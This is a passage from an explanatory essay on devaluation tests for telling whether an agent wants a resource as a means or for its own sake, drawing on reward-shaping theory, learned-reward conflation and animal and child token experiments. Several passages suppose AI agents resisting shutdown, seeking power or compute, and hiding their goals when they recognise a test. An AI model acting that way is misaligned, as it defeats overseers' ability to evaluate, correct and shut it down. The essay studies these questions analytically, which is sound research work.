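The theorem needs an extra condition if the task ends. Suppose it ends after the agent has picked up the coin and kept it for two more steps. The agent is then ahead by $9 - 0.9 - 0.81 = 7.29$ and never has to give that gain back. It therefore has a reason to hold a coin at the end, whether or not the coin is useful.

The solution is to set the potential of every final state to zero, so that the last step takes back whatever shaping reward the agent has left. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) credits this to Grzes (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*. More generally, the leftover amount must not depend on what the agent does, according to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

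Designers sometimes drop this condition deliberately. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* does so to get a stronger effect on learning speed, even though the best strategy may change. A tester could look for an agent trained this way by checking whether it grabs useless coins just before the episode ends.

The theorem also assumes that the agent plans optimally. An agent that looks only one step ahead counts the 9 points for picking up the coin but misses the points it loses later. For some common learning methods, the bonus has the same effect as giving the agent high initial value estimates for states where it has a coin, and experience then corrects those estimates. A partly trained agent may therefore chase coins that a fully trained one would leave alone.

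Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them, can make a worse strategy look best in some environment. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), this form of added bonus is still the only safe one even if it only has to be harmless in a much smaller set of environments.

One bonus that doesn't have this form rewards the agent for every step that it holds the coin and never takes that reward back. At 0.24 per step and $\gamma = 0.9$, holding the coin forever is worth $0.24/(1-0.9) = 2.4$, the same as holding the resource was worth to the agent with the terminal goal in the earlier arithmetic. An agent with this bonus will accept a loss of 1 to get a coin that has lost every use. It will also keep a coin rather than spend it on something worth 2. An agent that sees coins only as a means would spend it, unless it was waiting for something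 better.

### One step from the treasure

An agent that refuses to use the means can lose a great deal of reward, as the main example in Marklund and colleagues shows. The example has three states, which can be pictured as searching for a key, holding a key, and opening a chest. The rewards are 0 for each step of searching, $-1$ for each step with a key, and a large number $M$ for opening the chest. At each step the agent can stay or move on. Moving on from the search succeeds only with a small probability $\epsilon$. Moving on from holding the key always opens the chest, and then the agent has to start searching again.

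Suppose $M$ is 200 and $\epsilon$ is 1/98. An agent that always moves on will search for 98 steps on average, hold the key for one step and open the chest on the next. It earns an average of 199 every 100 steps, or 1.99 per step. In an extended version of the paper (2025), Marklund and colleagues give the general formula for this average, $\epsilon(M-1)/(1+2\epsilon)$. The worst strategy is to find a key and hold it forever, which earns an average of $-1$ per step.

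Suppose the reward for holding the key changes from $-1$ to $M/20 = 10$ and the other two rewards stay the same. An agent that holds the key forever gets 10 per step. An agent that opens chests gets 210 every 100 steps, or 2.1 per step, because each chest sends it back to a long search. The agent that maximizes this reward will therefore hold the key forever, one step away from a chest worth 200, and do as badly as possible by the original reward. A reward of about 2.03 per step for holding the key, roughly 1% of the reward for opening a chest, would be enough to cause this.

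Marklund and colleagues use this example to study a more general mistake, which is to confuse the reward of a state with its *value*. The value $V_*$ of a state is how much more than the average reward an agent can expect from there onward if it acts optimally. Holding a key has a low reward but a high value, because the chest comes next. With the numbers above, holding a key is worth about 195 more than searching, and being at the chest is worth about 198 more. A reward function $\hat r$ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant, it is a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the value:

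$$(1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*, \qquad 0 < \beta \le 1$$

The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. In the example, a $\beta$ of 0.016 is enough to make the agent keep the key. The paper's first theorem shows that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximizes $\hat r$ gets an average true reward of $-1$ if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ is small enough. When that minimum is 10%, the proof in the extended version requires $M$ to be above 900 and $\epsilon$ to be below 1/30.

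A bonus of 10 for finding the key would do no harm here if the agent lost the bonus when it used the key. The table compares the best strategy under three rewards in three situations. In the last column, the tester has changed the locks so that using a key only sends the agent back to searching.

| Reward for the key | Search takes 98 steps on average | Search takes 2 steps on average | Search takes 2 steps, but keys open nothing |
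|---|---|---|---|
| The original $-1$ per step | Opens chests | Opens chests | Leaves keys alone |
| $-1$ per step, plus 10 on gaining the key and minus 10 on losing it | Opens chests | Opens chests | Leaves keys alone |
| 10 per step | Keeps the key | Opens chests | Keeps the key |

When keys are easy to find, the agent that gets 10 per step for holding one still opens chests, because that earns it 52.5 per step. Until the devaluation, it behaves exactly like an agent that wants only treasure. The test works because the key has only one use. If keys also bought something worth more than 1 per step to their holder, all three agents would keep them in the last column.

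When the search is long, no devaluation is needed to show that the agent wants the key for its own sake, because it will stand next to a full chest, holding the key, and not open it.

### How a learned reward can mistake means for ends

Designers could make this mistake themselves by rewarding a means in order to speed up learning, but Marklund and colleagues concentrate on rewards that a program learns from people's choices. In a common method, people pick the better of two short clips of behavior, over many such pairs, and the program looks for a reward function that would explain their choices. The method assumes that people judge each clip only by the rewards within it.

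In practice, people also care about where a clip ends. If one clip ends with the agent holding a key and the other ends with the agent empty-handed, they will probably pick the first because they expect the key to lead to treasure. The method can account for this choice only by assigning a high reward to holding a key.

In the paper's model, a person judges a clip by the rewards along the way plus the value of its last state. If two one-step clips start in the same state $s_0$ but end in $s_1$ and $s_1'$, the reward for $s_0$ cancels out and the person's choice depends on $V_*(s_1) - V_*(s_1')$. The program treats that difference as $\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1')$. With unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward therefore equals the value plus a constant, which is the highest possible degree of conflation.

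An agent that maximizes this learned reward in the three-state example will hold its key forever if $M$ exceeds $(1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. If $\epsilon$ is 1/98, any $M$ above about 1.01 is enough. Longer clips would instead produce a mixture of reward and value, which Marklund and colleagues expect to cause severe misalignment too.

They find the same pattern in an experiment published by Ibarz and colleagues in 2018, in which an agent played the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder to reach a key that would let it complete the level. Its learned reward was high when it moved up the ladder, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely instead of going on to the key.

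A learned reward can carry information about means without this problem. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and colleagues on a reward that measures how far each action falls short of the best available one. Using this reward amounts to adding the bonus in Ng and colleagues' theorem to the true reward, with the value of each state as its potential, so the best strategies stay the same. But Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly when trained on a learned version that was only approximately right.

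According to Marklund and colleagues, conflation is dangerous in environments where the agent can't often return to states with high reward but can often return to states that have high value and a reward well below average. Money fits the second condition well because its owner can hold it every day. Power also fits it well.

These results cover learned reward functions and the strategies that maximize them, but the paper doesn't test what trained agents want. A network trained on such a reward may not end up pursuing it, because of goal misgeneralization. The theorems about holding the key forever cover only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures in more complex environments but leave a general theorem to later work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases.

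They also apply the idea to survival. Suppose people want an agent to shut itself down, and the learned reward function gives it some reward for each step toward shutdown. The agent may then stay on to keep taking those steps. Marklund and colleagues describe this as treating self-preservation as an end in itself. But the agent stays on to collect more reward, so its survival is still a means, and a tester would be wrong to call it a terminal goal.

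## What does continued pursuit show?

An agent that keeps pursuing a resource after a devaluation test may want it for its own sake, may have another use for it, or may want it only for the named goal and have failed to stop. All three kinds of agent sometimes continue, but not equally often, so continued pursuit is evidence about which kind of agent it is.

### How much one result counts

A result supports a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more likely it is. If agents with a terminal goal continue pursuing something ten times as often as agents without one, the ratio is 10, and seeing an agent continue raises the odds that it has a terminal goal from 1:9 to 10:9. If both continue equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

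As an illustration, suppose an agent that wants a resource for its own sake keeps pursuing it with a probability of 0.95, since getting it occasionally takes too much effort. An agent that wants the resource only for the named goal continues with a probability of 0.05, and an agent with another use for it continues with a probability of 0.9. Continued pursuit is then 19 times as likely from the first agent as from the second, but only 1.06 times as likely as from the third.

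Take the key first. The tester starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the agent wants keys for their own sake, an 85% chance that it wants them only to open chests, and a 5% chance that it has some use for them that the tester missed. The overall chance that the agent continues is

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.85 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.095 + 0.0425 + 0.045 = 0.1825$$

The terminal goal accounts for 0.095 of this, so if the agent continues, the tester should raise the chance of a terminal goal from 10% to about 52%.

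For money, the tester also starts at 10% for a terminal goal, but gives 20% to the named goal and 70% to other uses. The sum is now

$$0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.20 \times 0.05 + 0.70 \times 0.9 = 0.095 + 0.01 + 0.63 = 0.735$$

The terminal goal accounts for only about 13% of this. The tester has seen the same behavior and has barely learned anything.

A cleaner test of the named goal wouldn't help. Even if agents that cared only about the named goal never continued by mistake, the chance that money is a terminal goal would still be 13%, because nearly all the agents that continue without wanting money for its own sake have other uses for it. If the tester could devalue money enough that agents with other uses continued with a probability of 0.05 instead of 0.9, continued pursuit would raise the chance of a terminal goal to about 68%.

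Experiments on people suggest that other uses of a reward are easy to overlook. In two large satiety tests, most people who had pressed keys to earn two snacks kept pressing for the one they were full of, and the researchers concluded that these participants had formed a habit. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. Participants didn't have to eat the snacks during the test, so some may have wanted them for later. Others may have thought that earning more snacks meant performing better, or pressed because they were bored.

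*Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) describes similar cases. Smokers who had just had a cigarette kept working for more at a high rate, but regular smokers know they will soon want another. In two other experiments, symbols associated with two lemonades each prompted participants to work for the matching lemonade. Researchers then spoiled one of the lemonades with a bad-tasting additive. When participants had to drink what they earned right after each block of the test, the symbol for the spoiled lemonade no longer had this effect. When they could take their earnings away in bottles, the effect disappeared in the first block but came back in the second.

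### Stopping is informative, but less common

The table gives the tester's estimates before and after each result, using the same illustrative figures.

| | Key: before | Key: agent continues | Key: agent stops | Money: before | Money: agent continues | Money: agent stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it for its own sake | 10% | 52% | 0.6% | 10% | 13% | 1.9% |
| Wants it only for the named goal | 85% | 23% | 98.8% | 20% | 1.4% | 72% |
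| Has another use for it | 5% | 25% | 0.6% | 70% | 86% | 26% |
| Chance of this result | | 18% | 82% | | 73.5% | 26.5% |

If the agent stops, the tester can nearly rule out a terminal goal, even for money, because an agent that wants money for its own sake has no reason to stop when one shop closes. But the tester should expect the agent to stop in only about a quarter of tests with money, compared with about four-fifths of tests with keys. In the other three-quarters of the money tests, the agent continues and the estimate moves by three percentage points.

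A single partial devaluation of money can therefore show that an agent has no terminal goal of getting money, if the agent happens to stop pursuing it, but continued pursuit can't show that an agent has that goal, however many agents continue.

This assumes that agents with a terminal goal rarely stop. An agent that recognized the test might stop to hide what it wants. If half of the agents with a terminal goal did this, stopping would *raise* the chance that an agent has a terminal goal for money from 10% to 16%, and continuing would lower it to 7%. For the key, stopping would still lower the chance of a terminal goal, but only to about 6%.

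### Closing one use after another

The next step is to run more tests, removing a different use for the money each time. Repeating the same test adds little, because an agent that had another use for the money the first time still has that use.

Suppose the tester splits the 70% for other uses into 10% for each of four uses that come to mind and 30% for uses nobody has thought of. For simplicity, suppose also that each agent has exactly one reason for wanting money and stops pursuing it exactly when that reason is gone. The tester closes the named goal and then the four other uses, one at a time, and the agent continues throughout. The chance of a terminal goal rises from 10% to 12.5%, 14.3%, 16.7%, 20% and finally 25%. The tester then has no known uses left to close. To finish at 90%, the tester would have needed to give the unlisted uses no more than about 1.1% at the start.

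The tester also has to keep each use closed while closing the next. Otherwise, an agent with two uses for money will keep pursuing it every time, because one use is always open.

Psychologists have spent decades studying whether people ever help others for the others' sake, a problem with the same structure. Helping someone in distress also benefits the helper, who may avoid blame or relieve an unpleasant feeling. In-Mind's *Altruism*, an article by social psychologists who worked on this question, compares the problem to one equation with two unknowns. Their solution is to change the situation so that helping no longer serves one of the possible goals. In their example, if a student is still interested in a subject after the grades are in, we can rule out better grades as the goal.

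The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues tested the selfish explanations this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. In a 1986 experiment, participants read notes from a lonely student called Janet and then had a chance to spend time with her. The researchers asked some participants to imagine how Janet felt and others to read objectively. They also led some to believe that nobody would know if they refused. If people help because they fear disapproval, secrecy should have removed the effect of imagining her feelings. But participants who had imagined how Janet felt offered more help than those who had read objectively, whether or not they thought anyone would find out.

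Another experiment tested whether people help in order to stop feeling bad. Participants watched a woman called Elaine appear to receive electric shocks, not knowing it was a scripted recording, and could offer to take her place. If they refused, some could leave, while others would have to watch eight more rounds. Participants who felt little empathy for Elaine helped less when they could leave, but those who felt a lot were willing to help even then.

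But this assumes that leaving would have made them feel better. Critics suggested that people with a lot of empathy expect to keep thinking about the victim after they leave, so only helping would bring relief. Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily participants expected to forget the victim, and empathy still led to helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that these experiments are strong evidence against two popular selfish explanations, but proposes another that nobody has systematically tested, which is that people help to avoid being punished by a god. Many people believe in such a god, and a sealed envelope wouldn't hide anything from it. People may also help because they want to follow a social norm, a motive that is neither selfish nor a concern for the other person.

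Batson thinks an open list of selfish explanations isn't a good enough reason to withhold judgment. He argued in 2011 that no known selfish explanation, or combination of them, fits the evidence, and that we should accept the remaining hypothesis until someone comes up with a plausible new selfish explanation. *Unto Others* (2000), a response to the critics Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson, similarly complains that experiments had already ruled out the supposedly new explanations they offered.

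A related dispute about habits gives Batson some support. Some psychologists hold that a goal lies behind all behavior, even habits. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, object that this claim can't be tested in practice. However many goals researchers rule out, somebody could still suggest another. On this view, "it must have had some other use" explains little until somebody says what the use was.

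That seems fair for a key in a small maze, but much less convincing for money or compute, because the tester knows they have unlisted uses. A tester who set the 30% in the example to zero would discard real information. De Houwer, Tanaka and colleagues argue in *Kicking the habit* that tests of this kind are valid only if they are sensitive enough and target the outcomes that might be controlling the behavior. With a resource that serves many different goals, the tester often doesn't know which outcomes those are.

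### When the agent slows down instead of stopping

In devaluation tests, agents often reduce their pursuit without stopping. A tester who records only whether the agent continues will miss this reduction, which can be useful information.

The agent with six ends in the earlier arithmetic would give up as much as 9.4 to get the resource before the test and 2.4 afterward. An agent that valued the resource at 9.4 purely for its own sake would still give up 9.4. If getting the resource requires giving up 1, both agents continue, and a yes-or-no test can't tell them apart. Raising that amount until each agent quits would show that the named goal was about three-quarters of the first agent's reason for pursuing the resource and no part of the second's.

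The remaining 2.4 is still ambiguous, but a graded measure can help here too if the tester knows some of the other uses. Closing three of the five minor ends lowers the 2.4 to 0.96, a drop of 0.48 for each. At that rate, closing all five would leave nothing. Suppose another agent has the same five ends but also places a value of 1 on holding the resource for its own sake. It would give up 3.4 with all five open and 1.96 with two open. The rate is the same, but closing all five would leave 1.

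A leftover like this narrows the search by showing how much the known uses leave unexplained. It doesn't show that the agent has a terminal goal, since an unlisted use worth 1 would leave the same amount. The extrapolation also requires the values of the uses to add up. They don't for a single coin, which can be spent only once, so removing one use might hardly lower what the agent would give up for it.

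As Eder and Dignath explain, rats often work less for a food that has made them sick but don't stop completely, and researchers have treated the remaining effort as a sign of habit. That conclusion has sometimes gone too far, since the rats may instead have been checking whether the lever still gave them nothing, or the food may not have lost all of its appeal.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations by using money. In the experiment, 107 students pressed keys to earn pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each of which added to their pay. Then they learned from a message that gold would now reduce their pay. People might keep collecting a devalued snack to eat later, but the students had no such reason to keep collecting gold. After the message, 71 of them pressed much less for gold, and most of the other 36 pressed somewhat less. Three days of training produced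 no more persistence than one day, which is hard to explain if the persistence was habit.

The students also rated how pleasant they found gold and diamonds after the announcement. Those who more clearly preferred diamonds shifted their pressing further away from gold (correlation 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the two snack experiments and found similar but weaker correlations, 0.20 and 0.28, between how far the snack lost its appeal and how far people changed their pressing. The correlations are modest and the analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that some people kept pressing because they still wanted the outcome.

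A graded measure also needs a sensible baseline. This experiment used pressing after the announcement minus pressing before it. A few students never pressed for gold during the test, but the analysis put them in the group that supposedly ignored the devaluation, because they had hardly pressed before the announcement either.

Habit is a fourth explanation for continued pursuit, besides the three in the table, and a tester who ignores it will mistake some of its effects for those of a terminal goal. An agent that wants money partly for its own sake and partly to pay for things belongs in more than one row of the table.

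### Does it matter which kind of agent it is?

Someone worried about an AI system taking over computers may not care why it wants them. The page from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies points out that a superintelligent AI's terminal goals seem hard to predict, while some of its instrumental goals don't. Tarsney sets out the usual argument for catastrophic risk, and no step in it requires an agent to want power for its own sake. It does require that agents tend to seek power as a means, that developers can't rule this tendency out before they release a system, and that the system is capable enough to do serious harm. Tarsney isn't sure how much weight the argument deserves.

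An agent that wants a resource only as a means stops pursuing it for different reasons than an agent that wants it for its own sake. Suppose an agent has been gathering compute to prove a theorem. The developer could let it finish the proof, give it a proof that someone else has found, or cancel the project. Any of these should end the agent's interest in getting more compute if it wanted compute only for the proof, but none of them will if it wants compute for its own sake. In that case, the developer would have to keep the compute out of reach or retrain the agent.

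The difference also affects what a developer can offer a system in exchange for stepping aside. More reward might work on a system that wanted to stay in use only to earn reward, but it would not work on the deployment influence seeker that Redwood Research describes.

*Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents* (2026) starts from the premise that an agent that maximizes its expected time alive can behave just like one that stays alive only to collect reward. That can hold while there is reward to collect. But once the second agent is certain that no more reward is coming, only the first still has a reason to stay alive.

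Published evidence on language models doesn't yet answer this question. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews two studies of self-preservation and finds that both relied on conspicuous, acute situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and that neither examined slower behavior, such as acquiring resources. The review concludes that the evidence can't yet distinguish self-preservation as a means to another goal from simpler patterns of behavior that the scenarios triggered.

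The developer's three options are also devaluations, so an agent with another use for compute will keep gathering it after the proof is done. Continued gathering is still useful to know about, because a developer who finds that nothing ends the agent's interest in compute has to restrict its access, whatever the reason for it.

How much the distinction matters in practice therefore depends on the agent's other goals. If the agent has a limited job, the distinction determines whether finishing or canceling that job will be enough to end the pursuit. But an agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as it can, an example from the *If Anyone Builds It* page, will never have enough digits and can always use another computer. For as long as it runs, its pursuit of compute will look much the same as that of an agent that wants compute for its own sake.

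## What happens when tokens with several uses are devalued in animals and people?

Token experiments are the closest researchers have come to a devaluation test of money. A token is worth nothing in itself. The experimenter decides what it buys and can take away one or all of its uses.

A *reinforcer* is anything that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it did to get it. Food does this without training, but a poker chip does it only after the animal learns to exchange it for something like food, which makes the chip a *conditioned* reinforcer. In 1953 the psychologist B. F. Skinner described the *generalized conditioned reinforcer*, which gets its power from two or more other rewards instead of one. According to Tan and Hackenberg's *Pigeons' Demand and Preference for Specific and Generalized Conditioned Reinforcers* (2015), money is the standard example, and Skinner also included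 other people's attention and approval.

Skinner expected tokens with several uses to be stronger and more dependable reinforcers than tokens with only one. An animal that is no longer hungry has no use for a chip that buys only food, but it should keep working for a chip that also buys other things it needs. Tan and Hackenberg point out that hardly anyone had tested this idea in the sixty years since Skinner proposed it.

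### Chips for thirsty chimpanzees

In 1936 John Wolfe reported an experiment in which three chimpanzees chose between yellow chips, which could be exchanged for water, and black chips, which could be exchanged for peanuts. Wolfe deprived them of either food or water for 16 hours beforehand, alternating between the two every two days. All three generally chose the chips for whichever they had been denied, according to the summary in *Generalized Conditioned Reinforcement with Pigeons in a Token Economy* (DeFulio, Yankelevitz and colleagues, 2014). The effect was stronger in other chimpanzees that had gone 24 hours without one and had filled up on the other before the test.

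Each of Wolfe's chips had a single use, so a chimpanzee that wasn't thirsty had little reason to want a yellow chip, which bought water. No chip bought both water and peanuts. DeFulio and colleagues note that such a chip would have let Wolfe study general tokens, and that none of the dozens of later laboratory experiments with tokens studied them either.

An old anecdote shows how a token can keep some appeal after its uses seem to have run out. The magazine Natural History described a monkey called Trader, studied by a psychologist whom Wolfe's research had inspired. Trader sometimes handed over yellow chips that bought nothing, usually just after he had eaten a lot of his favorite food. The writer joked that Trader liked making a deal for its own sake. Trader may also have liked the attention, which would be another use for a chip the psychologist thought was worthless.

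### Taking away one use

DeFulio and colleagues tested six pigeons in a chamber with a food panel at one end and a water panel at the other, 50 centimeters apart. The tokens were small lamps. A pigeon pecked one key to light a lamp and a second key to start an exchange period. Each further peck then turned off a lamp and delivered three seconds of access to grain or a little under a milliliter of water. The pigeons could exchange green tokens only for food, red tokens only for water, and white tokens for either.

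In one experiment, the pigeons had all the food they wanted in their home cages but had to work for water. They could earn tokens from only one panel at a time. When it was the food panel, they earned about twice as many white tokens as green ones, then walked to the other end of the chamber and bought water. Overall, they exchanged 92% of the white tokens they earned for water.

In a later experiment, DeFulio and colleagues compared a period when water was scarce with one when food was scarce. When water was scarce, the pigeons mostly earned water tokens, but they also earned white tokens, which they spent mainly on water. When food was scarce, they mostly earned food tokens and spent the white tokens they earned almost entirely on food.

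Making one good free only partly devalues a white token, because the token, like the single coin in the earlier arithmetic, is worth as much as the best thing it can buy. To a thirsty pigeon, free food takes away almost none of that value. The record of what the pigeons bought points to this as the reason they kept earning white tokens whichever of the two goods was free. A tester who saw only that they kept earning them might conclude that they had come to like the tokens themselves.

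Tan and Hackenberg got a similar result without making anything free. Their six pigeons earned all their food and water by pecking a touchscreen for three hours a day, with two kinds of token on offer at a time. The pigeons spent most of their white tokens on water when the alternative was food tokens, and on food when the alternative was water tokens.

But the pigeons strongly preferred food tokens to white ones, which seems to conflict with Skinner's claim that general reinforcers are stronger. Tan and Hackenberg explain that when food tokens were available, a white token was in effect a water token, and these pigeons worked harder for food than for water. White tokens also took one extra peck to exchange. The pigeons' tolerance for high prices fits the first explanation. Tan and Hackenberg offered each kind of token alone and estimated the price above which a pigeon's consumption would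 fall proportionally more than the price rose. Adjusted for each pigeon's consumption at the lowest price, this was about 331 for food tokens, 215 for white and 99 for water.

A second use raises a token's value only if the agent sometimes wants the second thing more than the first, or can't get it as easily another way. Tokens with more varied uses may come closer to what Skinner expected. *Evaluation of Generalized and Specific Token Reinforcement* (Traxler, 2018) compared tokens for salty snacks, tokens for food and drinks in a small marketplace, and tokens for money on a gift card, and found that the more general the token, the more participants valued it.

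### Raising the price of the other route

In *Substitution Effects in a Generalized Token Economy with Pigeons*, Andrade and Hackenberg (2017) used four of the pigeons from the 2014 experiments. Both panels now worked at the same time, so a pigeon could earn food tokens or white tokens at one end of the chamber and water tokens or white tokens at the other. Each token took five pecks to earn, and the pigeons got all their food and water in a daily 90-minute session. They earned an average of 202 tokens per session and spent about four-fifths of them on food. Three pigeons earned mainly white tokens, while 89% of the fourth pigeon's tokens were food or water tokens.

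Andrade and Hackenberg then raised the number of pecks needed to earn either kind of token at the food panel from 5 to 50, leaving the water panel at 5. All four pigeons earned fewer tokens at the food panel and more white tokens at the water panel, though one changed its behavior only when the food panel required 100 pecks. They exchanged most of those white tokens for food. White tokens made up 87% of the tokens they earned at the water panel, and even the pigeon that usually ignored them earned them there. When the water panel required more pecks instead, most of the pigeons did the reverse.

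Switching protected the pigeons from most of the price increase. Prices on one panel rose tenfold, but the pigeons earned and spent only 18% fewer tokens than before and still got 77% of their usual food and water.

The pigeons worked much harder for the white tokens on the water panel, although nothing about those tokens had changed. A devaluation test could easily have the same side effect. If the tester makes one resource less useful for an end, the agent may turn to another resource that serves the same end. A tester watching only the second resource would then see the agent pursue it more for no apparent reason.

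### Taking away every use

In the second half of the experiment, every token again took five pecks to earn, and Andrade and Hackenberg tried two ways of making tokens useless. One was to give the pigeons free food and water outside the sessions. The pigeons could still exchange tokens for both, but no longer depended on tokens to get them. The other was to stop delivering food or water in exchange for tokens. The pigeons could still light tokens, but trying to exchange one only turned off its lamp and sounded a brief beep.

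There was also a condition in which the lamps stayed dark but pecking still led to exchange periods with food and water.

| Do pecks light tokens? | Can the pigeon get food and water in the session? | Are food and water free outside it? | What the pigeons did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Earned 236 tokens per session on average |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Earned 44 tokens per session on average |
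| Yes | No | No, but they got their usual amounts afterward | Fell to low levels within a few sessions |
| Yes | No | Yes | Fell to low levels within a few sessions |
| No | Yes | Yes | Worked at 78% of the rate in the condition just before |

The third row is the closest these experiments come to the test with the key and the chest. The pigeons had received no free food or water before the session, so both were as attractive as before, but the tokens no longer led to either. Five pecks still lit a token, so if the pigeons had wanted lit tokens for their own sake, they would have had good reason to continue. All four cut back sharply, though the published description doesn't give their exact level of responding by the end.

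Unlike the tests on rats, these conditions let the animals learn as they went. The pigeons had to try to spend a token and get nothing before they could discover that the exchange was broken. Their pecking in the first few sessions is therefore weak evidence of what they wanted, since they may have been acting out of habit or checking whether the exchange worked again. To tell an end from a means, we need to look at what the animal does after it has had time to find out. The pigeons had between 6 and 11 sessions for this when food and water were scarce, and 6 when both were free.

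### Why the pigeons still earned 44 tokens

Free food and water cut the pigeons' token earning by more than four-fifths, but the birds still earned 44 tokens per session. The fourth row of the table is good evidence that they didn't earn these because they valued tokens for their own sake. In that condition, food and water were also free and tokens were just as easy to light, but the tokens couldn't be exchanged for anything, and the pigeons nearly stopped earning them.

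A more likely explanation is that free food outside the session didn't fully devalue the tokens. The pigeons spent 93% of these tokens on food. Even with unlimited food in their cages, they had no free food during the 90 minutes in the chamber, and a few seconds of grain may have been worth five pecks even to a pigeon that wasn't very hungry. Similarly, DeFulio and colleagues had found that their pigeons occasionally bought whichever good was free at home, but rarely when earning a token took more than one peck. Researchers could test this explanation by requiring more pecks per token in the free-food condition and seeing whether the 44 tokens disappeared.

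DeFulio and colleagues suggest another reason. A pigeon that drinks more tends to eat more as well, so purchases of food and water often rose and fell together even when one of them was free. The uses of a token therefore aren't always separate, and a tester can't always remove them one at a time. Leaving water scarce can maintain some of the demand for food.

In the last row of the table, pecking still brought food and water, so it is unsurprising that the pigeons continued. The paper's summary mentions that they kept responding even when this no longer produced tokens, which is easy to misread as behavior with no purpose.

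Andrade and Hackenberg are more concerned with the opposite problem, that the tokens may never have mattered much, since the pigeons worked almost as hard with the lamps dark. They give several reasons for caution. The exchange keys were still lit, and their lights came closer in time to the food than the tokens did. The pigeons had spent years on similar tasks. A single peck was enough to start an exchange, and tokens show their influence more clearly when the exchange takes more work. Food was also worth little to the pigeons at that point, so anything associated with it would be worth little too.

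The 22% drop could still mean that the pigeons valued the lamps, but they may have valued them as information. In the 2014 experiments, pigeons that had to work to open an exchange saved up far fewer tokens first if the lamps stayed dark. A lit lamp shows a pigeon that it has earned a token and can now exchange it. Tan and Hackenberg describe a long-running dispute about whether stimuli like these work as rewards or as signposts, and cite a 2015 experiment by Bullock and Hackenberg in which tokens did either, depending on the arrangement. Signposts help an animal reach a reward, so an animal that works a little harder when it can see its tokens isn't necessarily working for the tokens themselves.

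The tokens' uses don't explain one other finding as well. Across the 2014 and 2017 experiments, when general and specific tokens cost the same and bought the same thing, five of six pigeons usually preferred the general ones, in 32 of 40 conditions. Yet in the 2017 baseline, the pigeons rarely used the extra flexibility, spending nearly all white tokens at the panel where they had earned them. Andrade and Hackenberg suggest that the preference may have come from the lights, since a white token lit exchange keys on both panels, or from earlier training. The preference wasn't strong enough to keep the pigeons earning white tokens that bought nothing.

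### A boy who had eaten enough

The experiment with children, reported in Russell's master's thesis *Using Progressive Ratio Schedules to Evaluate Edible, Leisure, and Token Reinforcement* (2013), is much smaller. Three children aged seven and eight with developmental delays or autism solved addition problems they already knew how to do. The first reward took one problem, the second took two more, the third took three more, and so on until the child said "I'm done." The *break point* is the number of problems solved for the last reward earned. A child who reaches a break point of 11 has solved 66 problems in total.

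The rewards were snacks, a minute with a toy or game, or tokens that the child could exchange afterward for either. Two of the children worked longest for tokens. The third, a seven-year-old whom Russell calls Damien, worked longest for snacks, with a break point of 11 compared with 7 for tokens. He spent all his tokens on snacks, so tokens mostly gave him the same reward after a delay.

Russell then tested Damien alone, letting him eat as much as he wanted of his three favorite snacks before he started work.

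| Before the session | What tokens bought | Break point for snacks | Break point for tokens | What he did with his tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Three snacks or three toys and games | 10 | 11 | Bought snacks |
| 5 minutes of free snacks | Three snacks or three toys and games | 9 | 9 | Refused to spend them |
| 10 minutes of free snacks | Three snacks or anything to play with in the classroom | 0 | 11 | Bought toys and games |
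| Nothing | Three snacks or a wider choice of toys and games | 7 | 7 | Bought toys and games |

The third row shows the pattern Skinner would have predicted. After ten minutes of free snacks, Damien did no work for more of them, but he worked as long for tokens as he had at the start and spent them on something else. *Using progressive ratio schedules to evaluate tokens as generalized conditioned reinforcers* (Russell, Ingvarsson and colleagues, 2017), a later version of the study, reports this test for two children. Eating beforehand reduced their work for snacks but not for tokens, and they chose to work for toys and games instead.

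Between the second and third rows, Russell both doubled the time with the snacks and added many more things to buy, which weakens this as a devaluation test. The additions could have raised the value of a token while the snacks lowered it. Damien's break point for tokens might have fallen if the choice of toys had stayed the same.

In the stage shown in the second row, Damien worked for tokens in every token session and then refused to exchange them for anything on offer. This doesn't establish that he wanted the tokens for their own sake, because he was also still working for snacks, up to the same break point, and Russell concluded that five minutes hadn't been long enough for him to get full. He may also have liked the work, since his teachers had reported that he sometimes exchanged his tokens for extra lessons. If so, solving the problems was part of the reward, and he might have solved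 them for no tokens at all. Sessions of arithmetic with no reward, or with tokens that bought nothing, would have helped to find out, but the thesis includes neither.

It would also have helped to know whether he wanted to keep the tokens he refused to spend. Someone who wants tokens for their own sake should mind giving them up more than someone who has just found nothing to buy.

### Two uses, both known

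The three experiments used twelve different pigeons, because Andrade and Hackenberg's four had all been in the first one. The pigeons differed so much that one had the opposite preference from most of the others. The children had used tokens at school for 14 months to two years before the study, and Russell warns that children with a different history might not behave the same way. *Token Reinforcement* (2023), a blog post from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, still has "strangely under-explored" in its title.

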